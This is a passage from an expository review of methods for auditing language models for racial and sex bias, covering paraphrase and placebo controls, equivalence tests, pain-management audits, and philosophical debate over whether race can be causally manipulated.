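But all of these tests measured the size of the changes and ignored their direction. Suppose each paraphrase moves an applicant's chance of approval by 5 points, up for half the applicants and down for the others, while changing "man" to "woman" lowers everyone's chance by 3 points. The flip changes each application less than the paraphrase does, so a test of size would not detect it. Yet the flip lowers the average chance of approval by 3 points, while the paraphrases leave it unchanged. The result of 0 out of 14 on DiscrimEval is therefore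 good evidence that the models were no more sensitive to race than to rewording, but much weaker evidence that the average shift of 1.00 was noise. Testing whether it was noise would require comparing it with the average shift from the paraphrases.

Paraphrasing a prompt can also shift a model's average response. Yang and colleagues repeated an older study of GPT-2 Large on Q-Pain, a set of cases about pain treatment, and found 5 significant differences among 28 comparisons of race and gender groups. In 4 of those 5, the paraphrase also significantly changed the average probability of refusing treatment. An auditor who looks only at the direction of the average shift can still mistake a reaction to wording for a reaction to race.

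### How strict the comparison should be

One objection to the paraphrase test is that it sets too high a bar. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that no rewording of a medical case is certain to preserve its meaning. A small change can make the patient sound more or less reliable, or make one diagnosis seem more likely. If a paraphrase changes the meaning, it is reasonable for the model's answer to change, and the effect of gender then has to exceed a baseline that reflects more than sensitivity to wording.

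To check that the test was not too strict to detect an effect, the researchers swapped the patient's gender and asked, "Is this patient male?" The answer changed for 87 percent of patients with the smaller model and 96 percent with the larger one, far more than with a paraphrase. Adding a year to the patient's age had almost no effect on the answer. These checks show that the test can detect a huge effect and rarely gives a false positive, but they give little evidence of how well it detects effects of a few points. For long edits, the threshold for detecting an effect was sometimes too low because the paraphrases often fell short of the target length. The gender swaps were short, and nearly all of their paraphrases matched the target length.

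The right comparison also depends on the question. A hospital that wants to know whether a model is especially sensitive to gender can reasonably compare the effect of changing gender with the effect of a paraphrase. But a patient whose diagnosis would have changed if "he" had replaced "she" may not care that replacing "somewhat" with "fairly" could also have changed it, because for her that is a second fault in the model.

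An alternative is to insert a harmless word where the label would go. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026) did this in *Beyond Single-Attribute Auditing*, using questions that test for stereotypes but whose answers are given in the text, such as which of two students wants to major in science. They described the people as "White", "Black" or "standing" and recorded the change in the models' F1 score, a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1.

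| Model | "White" | "Black" | "standing" |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 Chat | +0.065 | +0.174 | −0.020 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 Reasoner | +0.034 | +0.118 | −0.006 |
| GPT-5-mini | +0.016 | +0.201 | −0.036 |
| Qwen3-235B | +0.011 | +0.016 | +0.022 |
| Qwen3-8B | −0.002 | +0.001 | +0.001 |
| Mean | +0.025 | +0.102 | −0.008 |

After subtracting the effect of "standing", the mean change was 0.033 for "White" and 0.110 for "Black", so inserting an extra word does not alone explain the effect. "Black" had a large effect in three models and almost none in the two Qwen models. The scores rose, meaning that these models answered more accurately when the people were Black, not that they treated Black people worse.

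This control is easier to pass than a paraphrase control. Its single placebo word, "standing", is common and bland, while the racial labels may be unusual in such sentences. A better comparison would use several placebo words, some as unexpected as the labels. Zhang and colleagues measured an average change in one direction. Their results do not conflict with those of Yang and colleagues, who used different tasks and mostly measured the size of changes. Yang and colleagues tested only one of these five models, Qwen3-8B.

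### Ratings, rankings and planted bias

The form of the question can also change an audit's result. In Lukk's FairFund-Bench, a 2026 benchmark about charitable aid, models favoured minority applicants when rating requests one at a time but penalized some of them when ranking requests side by side. If this happened generally, two auditors could test the same model with the same names and reach opposite conclusions. Vohra and Ravikiran tested whether the same thing happens in hiring, lending and medical triage. They sent 40,726 requests to five models and asked for a rating from 1 to 5, a yes-or-no decision or a ranking of four applications.

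It did not happen. They had planned 36 comparisons, covering three domains, three question formats and four groups, and none was significant after correction. A table of 36 null results could simply mean that the audit was too weak, so they measured what it was able to detect. One method was to plant a known bias in the triage rankings and see how much of it the analysis recovered:

| Planted gap, in rank positions | Recovered gap | 95 percent interval |
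|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.03 | −0.12 to 0.17 |
| 0.10 | 0.08 | −0.07 to 0.22 |
| 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.14 to 0.25 |
| 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.33 to 0.62 |

The audit reliably detected gaps of a quarter of a position or more. It could not distinguish the two smaller gaps from zero, although both had been introduced deliberately. The largest ranking gap in Lukk's study was 0.067 positions, so in triage this audit could have missed a bias of the size in dispute.

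Equivalence tests provide stronger evidence. Researchers choose a margin and conclude that an effect is smaller than the margin only if the whole 90 percent confidence interval lies within it. For hiring rankings, Vohra and Ravikiran used the 0.067-position penalty that Lukk reported as the margin. Their first sample was too small to pass, so they added 3,000 rankings. The combined data limited any penalty for Black names to 0.052 positions. For hiring ratings, where Black names had scored slightly higher, the limit was 0.084 points against a margin of 0.090. They could not exclude a 0.067-position penalty in the lending and triage rankings, where the smallest gaps they could expect to detect were 0.132 and 0.232 positions.

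List order had an effect at least comparable to that of the names. Being listed first moved an applicant up 0.11 positions, or 0.094 standard deviations, while the largest effect for any group was 0.049 standard deviations. The uncertainty range for the difference between these effects included zero, so the audit does not prove that order matters more. Still, an auditor who always listed the White applicant first could mistake an effect of order for an effect of race. Vohra and Ravikiran avoided this by rotating the names through every position.

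The researchers nearly made a similar mistake when they reworded the instructions. Black names seemed to lower ratings by 0.32 points, but the schedule had happened to assign weaker applications to Black names in that part of the study. Those applications had averaged 2.96 in the main test, while the ones now assigned to White names had averaged 3.39. Comparing the same applications reduced the apparent effect to 0.01 points.

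### When the model recognizes the test

Vohra and Ravikiran's study tested for bias by having models rank four applications that were identical except for the name. The instructions allowed ties, and the models gave all four equal ranks every time. They did the same when the only difference was a hobby or a neighbourhood, so the ties are not good evidence that the models were hiding their preferences from an auditor. Equal ranks are a sensible answer when qualifications are identical, but they give no information about how the models rank candidates whose qualifications differ.

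The researchers also showed the models requests they had received earlier and asked what each was for. Answering in their own words, the models described 89 percent of the obvious tests as checks for fairness or bias, and the same share of tests that varied only a hobby or neighbourhood. In a disguised version, the four applications differed in quality, and each race appeared equally often at every level of quality and in every position. The models described only 2 percent of the disguised requests as fairness tests.

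A multiple-choice version of the question gave much higher figures. When "a test of fairness or demographic bias" was one of the options, the models chose it for 70 percent of the disguised tests, but also for 74 percent of similar rankings in which race did not vary, so offering the option evidently prompted the answer. Vohra and Ravikiran therefore based all their conclusions about ranking on the disguised tests. The resulting bounds apply to rankings that allow ties. Lukk's study had forced the models to put every candidate in order, which may have caused part of the original reversal.

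### Pain ratings and opioids

*Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, an audit from November 2026, combined several of these controls. The researchers first gave four open-weight models six cases of acute pain and changed the patient's race and sex, using either labels or names. They compared each answer for any other patient with the answer for a White man with the same case and seed. A second study covered 24 configurations of 17 models and added the 50 Q-Pain cases.

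The first study shows how much the pairing of runs matters in practice. The table gives the share of pairs in which a model changed its mind about recommending a strong opioid when the prompt stated race and sex:

| Model | Same patient, different seed | Different patient, same seed | Different patient, different seed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 17.9% | 5.7% | 19.3% |
| Qwen3 14B | 6.2% | 1.0% | 6.4% |
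| Ministral-3 14B | 17.1% | 7.6% | 18.8% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 2.9% | 2.9% | 4.5% |

The first column is the noise floor. It is comparable with the third, because both use different seeds, and the two differ by less than 2 points for every model. The second column uses a shared seed, so comparing it with the first would wrongly suggest that changing the patient made Gemma 3 more consistent.

In the second study, sharing a seed did not help for 11 of the 22 configurations that accepted one, including all those that reasoned at length before answering. It probably fails for reasoning models because they often write more than a thousand tokens, and once two such texts diverge, shared noise no longer keeps them similar. The provider of Claude Haiku 4.5 did not accept a seed.

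None of the 1,386 comparisons in the second study was significant after correction across the whole study. Six were significant after a weaker correction within each model, and all six favoured Black patients. Every difference in pain ratings was equivalent to zero within one point on the 0-to-10 scale, which is a stronger finding than non-significance. The researchers considered that margin generous, since it is half the change that matters clinically to a patient, so they also tried narrower ones. On the Q-Pain cases, 237 of 238 differences were equivalent to zero within a quarter of a point.

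The evidence about opioids was much weaker. In the first study, the intervals were so wide that the researchers could not exclude differences of about 20 percentage points. A hospital that gave Black patients strong opioids 20 points less often than White patients would have a serious problem, and this study could have missed it. Running more seeds would not have helped much, because the uncertainty came from having only six cases. With six cases, the smallest possible p-value in the researchers' case-level test is 2/64, or 0.031. After correction for seven comparisons, that would not be significant, even if a model had treated the groups differently in every case.

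With the 50 Q-Pain cases, the bounds were tighter but still uneven. Of 238 differences in how often the models offered an opioid, 229 were equivalent to zero within 10 percentage points, but only 170 were within 5. Covering all 238 required a margin of 16.3 points. In 9 of the 17 configurations tested on these cases, the model offered the White man an opioid at least 95 percent of the time, so another patient's rate could be at most 5 points higher.

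An audit can also find no bias because the task leaves the model nothing to judge. In a pilot, each case included the patient's own pain rating, such as 9 out of 10, and two of the four models copied it every time, so ratings for different groups were almost identical. The researchers replaced the patient's rating with descriptions of behaviour, such as pacing or lying still in a dark room.

A single name can produce the opposite error. Gemma 3 seemed to rate the pain of all seven other groups slightly higher than that of White men. The two White men were named Greg Baker and Todd Walsh. On average, the model rated the other groups' pain 0.133 points higher than Baker's but only 0.010 points higher than Walsh's. The researchers did not formally test this difference, but if Baker had been the only White man, the audit would have suggested that the model rated everyone else's pain higher.

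The setup used to run a model can also affect its answers. When the prompt stated the patient's race and sex, a compressed copy of Gemma 3 on the researchers' own computer recommended the high opioid dose for the White man in 6 percent of answers, while a less compressed copy from a commercial provider did so in 31 percent. The copies also differed in software and prompt template, so compression may not be the cause. The gaps between patient groups did not change detectably. However, another group's rate could fall at most 6 percentage points below the White man's on the first copy, compared with 31 points on the second.

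## Whether race or sex can be separated from the traits that make it up

Suppose an auditor has ruled out sampling noise, wording and question format, and the model still gives a résumé a lower score under a Black name than under a White one. To call that gap an effect of race, the auditor has to assume that race is separate from the rest of the résumé. Some legal scholars and philosophers reject this assumption. They think an input flip can be ill-defined even if there is only one way to make it, because race and sex consist partly of the traits that the auditor holds fixed, so there may be no separate thing to change.

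### Changing one thing at a time

American courts often rely on this kind of separation. In *Bostock v. Clayton County* (2020), the Supreme Court ruled that an employer who fires a man for being gay discriminates against him because of sex. It applied the but-for test, in which a court considers whether the firing would still have happened if the employee's sex had been different. Under this test, courts "change one thing at a time and see if the outcome changes", according to the opinion, which Mossé and colleagues quote. Auditors do the same when they flip an input.

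The judges disagreed about what to hold fixed when changing the employee's sex. The majority compared the man with a woman attracted to men, whom the employer would not have fired, and concluded that sex made the difference. The dissenters compared him with a woman attracted to women, whom the employer would also have fired, and concluded that the cause was sexual orientation. Changing the employee's sex also changes either the employee's sexual orientation or the sex the employee is attracted to. Evidence about the employer cannot show which comparison the law requires.

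Title VII of the Civil Rights Act also contains a less demanding standard, which is met if race, sex or another listed characteristic was "a motivating factor" in the decision, even if other factors also motivated it. The decision in *Bostock* did not depend on this wording, but it could matter for an audit. Suppose an employer used the invented lender's formula to hire. For the applicant whose score a flip raises from 50 to 55, still short of 60, the attribute is not a but-for cause of the rejection. But it lowered the applicant's score by 5 points, which might make it a motivating factor if a court were willing to treat a term in a formula as a motive. *What's Sex Got To Do With Fair Machine Learning?* cites the wording as a reason to doubt that Pearl's direct effect captures what Title VII prohibits. Under either standard, a court still has to know what belongs to sex or race.

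### The modularity objection

The title of *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking* (Kohler-Hausmann, 2019) refers to a 1984 television sketch in which the comedian puts on white make-up to find out how New Yorkers treat a White man. Kohler-Hausmann, a legal scholar and sociologist, objects that researchers usually interpret résumé experiments and others like the sketch as if race were only its outward signs, such as skin colour or a name, which one could swap on an otherwise identical person. She accepts that such experiments can get round the problem that experimenters are unable to change a person's race. She holds that race is a social construction, a set of categories that slavery, colonization, segregation and immigration law produced over centuries. Skin colour and names matter because of that history, and they affect how people interpret everything else about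 a person.

Kohler-Hausmann and the philosopher Lily Hu turned this into an argument about causal graphs in *What's Sex Got To Do With Fair Machine Learning?*. It has four steps:

1. Causal graphs assume modularity. If a graph has one arrow from sex to choice of department and another from sex to admission, it must be possible to change one of these relations and leave the other as it was.
2. The arrows also assume that sex and choice of department are distinct, because a cause has to be something separate from its effects.
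3. Many of the supposed effects of sex are in fact part of what sex is as a social category.
4. Changing sex while holding those traits fixed, or changing the traits while holding sex fixed, therefore changes what sex means. The calculated "direct effect" need not be the effect that sex has in the actual world.

Their first example is religion. Suppose a graph has arrows from being Catholic to attending Sunday Mass, believing in the resurrection and accepting that the pope is infallible. By modularity, we should be able to send all Catholics to a Jewish service on Saturdays instead of Mass without affecting anything else that being Catholic causes. But it is doubtful that the result would still be Catholicism. When a thrown rock breaks a window, the cause and the effect are separate events. Mass, however, is part of what makes Catholicism the religion it is, much as hydrogen is part of water.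 Removing one hydrogen atom from a water molecule leaves a hydroxide ion, which has different properties.

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann then apply the argument to admissions at Berkeley, where 44 percent of male applicants and 35 percent of female applicants got in, but the gap disappeared within departments. A causal analyst would hold the department fixed to isolate the committee's reaction to sex. They reply that, in our society, "math is a male-y thing". More men than women apply to mathematics departments, people associate men with mathematics, and these facts are part of what it means to be a man or a woman. If women applied to mathematics as often as men, sex would have a different meaning. They don't see why the treatment of women in that world should determine whether Berkeley discriminated in this one.

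Their last example concerns what makes discrimination wrong. An admissions officer might reject people with attached earlobes because a childhood bully had them. This would be irrational and perhaps cruel, but it isn't the kind of wrong that discrimination law exists to prevent, because attached earlobes have no wider social meaning. Rejecting people with attached earlobes would be more serious if teachers and parents generally steered them away from mathematics. If a causal graph separates sex from all its social consequences, the trait that remains is much like having attached earlobes, and it is no longer clear why an effect of that trait would be discrimination.

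The argument is strongest against imagined changes to a whole society. One Catholic who stops going to Mass is still a Catholic, and Hu and Kohler-Hausmann agree that an experimenter could describe such a person to an employer and record the decision. Similarly, changing "Lakisha" to "Emily" on one résumé does not change the meaning of race in America. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann would answer that this still does not isolate race, because the meaning of the other facts on the résumé depends partly on the applicant's race.

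### Replacing race with perceived race

Many statisticians avoid the question of what race is by studying what the employer believes about the applicant's race. As Weinberger explains, Greiner and Rubin proposed in 2011 that the cause in a discrimination experiment is the decision-maker's perception of race. This fits the résumé experiment well, because nobody has to change anything that happened before the employer read the name. The proposal also seems natural for language models, which receive only the text.

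Weinberger mainly objects that the proposal requires too much detail. If a company calls back fewer applicants with Black names, that is evidence of discrimination even if nobody knows how many people read the résumés or when each of them first thought about race. He also points out that perceived race cannot simply replace race in a causal graph of hiring. An employer's perception of an applicant's race might explain the rejection, but it can't explain why the applicant had fewer opportunities to gain qualifications years earlier.

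Marcellesi (2013), in *Is race a cause?*, asks what causes an employer's perception of race. Suppose an employer judges race only by skin colour and pays people with darker skin less. If skin colour and race do not match perfectly, the employer will underpay some people outside the racial group and fail to underpay some people in it. Marcellesi thinks this would be discrimination by colour, not by race, unless race caused the perception. He also asks why researchers should replace race with perceived race but not replace work experience with perceived work experience. This second objection is weak for a résumé test, because the employer learns about both race and experience only from the résumé, and the auditor can treat them the same way.

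A more serious difficulty is that perceiving someone's race may not be separate from perceiving other things about them. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann illustrate this in *What Is Perceived When Race Is Perceived and Why It Matters* with a society that believes in witches. An anthropologist shows people a woman who moves her lips and waves a stick. In one version she has a pointed hat and warts on her nose, and in the other she does not. People who take her for a witch see her casting a spell with a wand. The others see a woman talking to herself and waving a branch. Her movements are the same, but the hat and warts change what people think she is doing.

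Their main example is a prosecutor who decides whether to charge someone. Researchers usually define the average effect of perceived race as

E[Y(b, x) − Y(w, x)]

Here E means the average over cases, Y is the decision, b and w are the perceptions that the arrested person is Black or White, and x is everything else in the file. The formula implies that x is the same on both sides. Suppose the file shows no earlier arrests, and the prosecutor believes that Black people are more likely to be arrested over their lifetimes. A clean record is then more surprising for the Black person than for the White one. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann therefore prefer

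E[Y(b bx) − Y(w wx)]

where bx is the record as a Black person's record and wx is the record as a White person's. They leave out the comma to show that the prosecutor receives the person and the record as a whole.

Some evidence supports them. They cite studies in which people were more likely to see a push as violent if the person pushing was Black, and to classify someone as White if that person wore high-status clothes. The original résumé experiment also supports their view, because better qualifications raised the callback rate much more for White names than for Black ones. Researchers can measure how much a name changes the way people interpret a particular fact, so the argument does not have to rest on a general theory of race.

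The result of a flip is still defined under this argument, because the change in output already includes any effect the attribute has on the weight of the other facts. The argument challenges the claim that everything else was equal. Suppose Black defendants in some city typically have three earlier arrests and White defendants one, and a prosecutor charges anyone with more arrests than is typical for their race. A White defendant with two earlier arrests would be charged, but a Black defendant with two would not. A flip would correctly show that race changed the decision. Someone who thinks equal records deserve equal treatment will call this discrimination against White people, while someone who thinks the extra arrests came from heavier policing of Black neighbourhoods may call it a fair correction.

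In a 2022 study, Gaebler and colleagues found that prosecutors charged Black and White people at similar rates when their records were similar. They took this as evidence that perceived race had little effect on charging. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann argue that the finding shows a lack of discrimination only if prosecutors ought to treat people with similar records alike. In their view, researchers who conclude that prosecutors did or didn't discriminate rely on a moral assumption and should state it. They don't claim that the prosecutors in this study discriminated.

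### Race as a bundle of parts

Sen and Wasow's 2016 proposal accepts more of the modularity objection. As Weinberger describes it, they compare race to a bundle of sticks. Experiments can change a single stick, such as the name on a résumé, but not the whole bundle. Researchers then don't have to find a single effect of race. The proposal also makes the conflicting results for names, dialect and labels less puzzling, because different parts of race need not have the same effect.

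The metaphor does not explain how the sticks relate to the bundle. Changing "Emily" to "Lakisha" tests for racial bias because the two names suggest different races. Nobody would call changing "Emily" to "Anne" a test of racial bias, although it also changes the name. Weinberger concludes that the name in these experiments works as a proxy for race, not as a part of it. Sen and Wasow do use the word "proxy", but a proxy is distinct from the thing it stands for.

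Mossé and colleagues report a different worry from Kohler-Hausmann, that changing the parts might change how they fit together. If researchers sent employers in one city enough applications from people called Jamal, the employers might change their minds about how common the name is among Black people, and so about what it signals. This is a reasonable objection to changes on a large scale. An audit of a few thousand résumés is unlikely to have such an effect, and repeated runs of a fixed language model can't, because nothing carries over from one run to the next.

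### Names as signals

Weinberger's own account starts from a thought experiment by Kohler-Hausmann. In an imaginary society, people called Royals wear purple capes and carry sticks, and everyone else steps off the pavement to let them pass. Kohler-Hausmann argues that an anthropologist who studied only the effect of capes would misunderstand the society, because people defer to Royals, not to capes. Weinberger agrees but points out that, because the cape is a reliable sign of rank, giving an ordinary person a cape and stick would still be a good test of whether people in the street treat Royals differently.

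He calls this signal manipulation. Let C be the category, S its signal and Y the outcome. Outside the experiment, S is normally s when C is c, and s′ when C is c′. The experimenter leaves C at c and changes S from s to s′, the value it would have had if C had been c′. The resulting change in Y is the effect of C that passes through S. The experimenter doesn't have to be able to edit the signal. A 2006 study by Grogger and Ridgeway relied on darkness to block it, comparing traffic stops by day and by night on the assumption that police can't see a driver's race in the dark.

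Weinberger uses paintings to show that a social construction can be separate from its signs. Buyers pay far more for an original than for an almost identical forgery, for social reasons rather than physical ones. Nobody can turn a forgery into an original to measure the effect on the price, but an experimenter could change what the catalogue says. The experiment would measure an effect of authenticity, even though authenticity is not a catalogue entry. He argues that race can likewise be a social status without consisting of the names and accents by which people recognize it.

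This account is persuasive where the auditor can isolate a signal, but often that is impossible. Kohler-Hausmann imagines a man and a woman who come to a job interview in the same dress. The employer's reaction would not fairly test how he treats men and women, because a dress means something different on a man. After the first American presidential debate of 2016, academics staged a play in which a man repeated Hillary Clinton's words and gestures and a woman repeated Donald Trump's. Many in the audience disliked the male Clinton more than the real one, and wondered why he smiled so much. This might mean that voters had not held Clinton's sex against her, or that people judge smiling differently in men and women. To correct for that difference, the director would have had to change the smile, then other gestures, and perhaps the jokes and the tone of voice.

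Weinberger accepts that causal language stops being useful when the list of signals is open-ended. He thinks experiments differ in this by degree, and he places the résumé test among the clearer cases because the employer knows only what is on the page. He also concedes that his account offers no way to separate race from class, so it does not help with names that signal both.

Mossé and colleagues object that Weinberger's account works only if nearly everything is a signal. A thick theory of race counts social facts, such as a person's neighbourhood, education and social position, as part of what race is, while a thin theory counts only appearance and ancestry. Weinberger seems to need a thin theory to keep race separate from all the traits in a causal graph, whereas the modularity objection assumes a thick one. He would probably reply that he only needs the name to be separate from the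 other signals in a particular experiment. This requirement is modest, but it is not met if a Black name changes how the employer interprets the school and the previous jobs.

Weinberger also has a strong argument against giving up on causation altogether. In most hiring, employers can legally reject someone because they dislike the person. A law against racial discrimination has to distinguish that case from rejection because of race, and it is hard to see how a court could do so without asking whether race made a difference. Kohler-Hausmann wants to draw a different distinction, between race and traits such as earlobes, which requires an account of what race means. A court needs both distinctions, so neither argument refutes the other.

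### Race as an abstraction

Mossé and colleagues think the dispute rests on the unnecessary assumption that race and its parts must appear in the same causal graph. They propose using two models at different levels of detail. Their example is a bird that has learned to peck at anything red. In the detailed model, an object's shade determines whether the bird pecks, while in the simpler model its colour does. An alignment is a rule that translates the detailed model into the simpler one. Here it assigns crimson and scarlet to red, and cyan and turquoise to blue.

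An alignment between a detailed model and a simpler one is causally consistent if making a change in the detailed model and then translating the result gives the same outcome as translating first and then making the matching change in the simpler model. Repainting a crimson object cyan stops the bird from pecking. In the simpler model, this is a change from red to blue, which also stops the pecking. The two models agree for any choice of shades. The table adds an invented second bird for which this is not true.

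| Shade | Colour in the simpler model | Bird trained on red | Second bird |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crimson | Red | Pecks | Pecks |
| Scarlet | Red | Pecks | Does not peck |
| Cyan | Blue | Does not peck | Does not peck |
| Turquoise | Blue | Does not peck | Does not peck |

Making the object red has no single effect on the second bird, because crimson works and scarlet doesn't. The same problem arises with total cholesterol.

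Shade and colour can't be separate variables in one modular graph, because nobody can turn a crimson object blue and keep it crimson. Redness can still affect a bird's behaviour, though. Mossé and colleagues argue that race can likewise consist of ancestry, appearance, name, education and social position and still have effects, as long as race and its parts appear in separate models. Modularity has to hold only within each model. This lets them accept a thick theory of race and keep the causal definition of discrimination.

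A résumé is a second simplification of the same person, since it keeps a few facts and leaves out the rest. Take two résumés that differ only in the name. Let race₁ be the most common race among people who could have the first résumé, and race₂ the most common among people who could have the second. The experiment measures an effect of race if

P(callback | do(race₁)) − P(callback | do(race₂)) = P(callback | do(résumé₁)) − P(callback | do(résumé₂))

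An auditor measures the effect of a particular edit to a résumé, such as replacing "Greg" with "Jamal". The effect of changing race has a single value only if different ways of changing it have the same effect. Replacing Harvard with Howard, a historically Black university, also changes the race that a résumé suggests, but employers may react differently to that edit than to the change of name.

The main difficulty for this account is therefore whether any consistent alignment exists. Mossé and colleagues treat this as largely an empirical question. The evidence so far is discouraging for language models, because Tonneau and colleagues often reached opposite conclusions about which race a model favoured when they used different cues. Most of the gaps were small, so an alignment might still be approximately consistent, with nearly every cue having an effect close to the average. But someone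 has to decide how close is close enough and how much weight to give each cue. Mossé and colleagues accept that these decisions depend partly on what makes discrimination wrong.

The approach also answers the suggestion that discrimination claims are not causal at all. Suppose a girl called Oona is not allowed to watch *Game of Thrones* because she is a child. One can ask whether she would be allowed to watch it if she were an adult, or if society had different rules about what children may do. Critics of causal models have drawn attention to the role of such rules. Mossé and colleagues argue that both questions are causal, but that the first is about changing Oona's place in the existing categories, while the second is about changing what the categories consist of. An input flip can address only the first kind of question.

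### What each account makes of a résumé test

All these writers can accept that employers in the original résumé experiment discriminated. They disagree about why the experiment shows it.

| Account | Response to the modularity objection | What a gap between the two names shows |
|---|---|---|
| Kohler-Hausmann, with Hu | Accepts it and gives up the idea that discrimination is the effect of race alone | Discrimination, provided that people with these credentials ought to get the same treatment |
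| Greiner and Rubin | Replaces race with the employer's perception of race | An effect of perceived race |
| Sen and Wasow | Replaces race as a whole with its separate parts | An effect of one part of race, the name |
| Weinberger | Denies that a social category must consist of its signs | An effect of race that passes through the name |
| Mossé and colleagues | Denies that race and its parts must appear in one graph | An effect of race, if other ways of changing race have similar effects |

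Kohler-Hausmann considers discrimination a "thick" ethical concept, the philosopher Bernard Williams's term for concepts that both describe and judge, such as "coward" or "brutality". Measuring a difference in callbacks covers only the description. In her view, the experiment convinces people because they already believe that employers should treat equally qualified Black and White applicants alike. This seems to explain why readers found the result so troubling, but the causal comparison was still necessary to find out whether employers in Boston and Chicago did treat them alike.

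The accounts also disagree about some unusual cases, such as when an employer rejects a White applicant after mistaking him for a Black one. If perceived race is the cause, this is plainly racial discrimination. Weinberger suggests that it may not be, because he thinks the main concern is how people are treated when others perceive their race correctly. The legal scholars Onwuachi-Willig and Barnes, whom Hu and Kohler-Hausmann cite, say that it is discrimination, because the employer acted on the same harmful ideas about Black people. The question is hard to avoid in audits with fictional applicants, who have no actual race for an employer or language model to identify correctly.

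### Deciding what to hold fixed

Despite these disagreements, the recent philosophical accounts agree that choosing what to hold fixed is partly a moral decision. Weinberger holds an applicant's qualifications fixed, even though they may carry information about race, because in the case he considers, an employer who relies on them is not thereby discriminating. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann argue that making two people alike in one respect can make them different in another. A prosecutor who reads matching files on a Black man and a White man arrested in Brownsville, a poor and largely Black part of Brooklyn, may find only the White man's presence there surprising. Someone has to decide which kind of similarity entitles the two men to the same treatment.

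Mossé and colleagues separate the choice of which traits to hold fixed from the question of what race or sex consists of. Suppose an auditor sends a man and a woman to interviews, both in skirts, to learn whether employers treat men who break the rules of dress worse than women who follow them. Holding the skirt fixed is the right design for that question because skirts are part of how society defines gender. If every trait held fixed had to be separate from gender, the design would wrongly imply that clothing has nothing to do with gender.

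A résumé that lists a largely White school and neighbourhood may fit many people called Greg but very few called Jamal. An auditor can still submit it under both names to test whether employers treat Black graduates of that school fairly. Even if the auditor finds no gap, employers may treat Black graduates of other schools worse.

The verdict in the *Bostock* case depended on which values gender can take. An abstraction could have four values for gender, dividing both men and women into those who conform to social expectations and those who do not. Having a partner of the same sex would then be a form of nonconformity, and firing a man for it would be treatment based on gender. If gender has only two values, sexual orientation looks like a separate trait. According to Mossé and colleagues, critics of the case think both the majority and the dissenters were wrong to treat sex as a biological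 fact separable from its social meaning.

In *Discrimination, Causation, and Detecting Normative Phenomena*, an early workshop draft, Hu (2026) argues that a direct effect of race cannot be defined without moral judgements. Pearl's definition holds everything else fixed, but Hu objects that "everything else" has no natural limit, because one can always insert another variable between a cause and its effect. Suppose an employer rejects Black applicants out of hostility. Race leads to hostility, which leads to rejection, so holding the hostility fixed removes the effect of race, even though the employer is clearly discriminating. An auditor could make the same mistake with a language model by changing the name in the prompt and then restoring all of a later layer's activations to their original values, which would keep the output the same however biased the model was.

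An auditor can avoid that mistake by specifying which inputs to hold fixed and letting the model's internal workings respond. This makes the direct effect of an input field precise, but it does not settle which inputs to hold fixed. Hu's example is a company that hires mainly through referrals from employees, whose friendships follow racial lines. Suppose the company hires 20 percent of the applicants its employees refer and 5 percent of the others, and employees refer 40 percent of White applicants but only 10 percent of Black applicants. The company then hires 11 percent of White applicants and 6.5 percent of Black applicants, but there is no gap among applicants with the same referral status. Hu argues that the choice between comparing all applicants and comparing those with the same referral status depends on a view of how racial inequality arises and who is responsible for it, so researchers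 can't finish the causal analysis first and leave the moral questions for later.

That conclusion seems too strong for the referral example. People can agree on all the figures, and even on the causal graph, while disagreeing about whether the company may rely on referrals. Path-specific counterfactual fairness likewise separates the causal graph from the judgment about which of its paths are fair. Hu's argument is stronger when people disagree about the graph itself. An analyst who treats segregated friendships as an effect of race can draw an arrow from race to referrals and then ask whether that path is fair. But a thick theory of race implies that these friendships are part of what race is, so the analyst can't draw that arrow.
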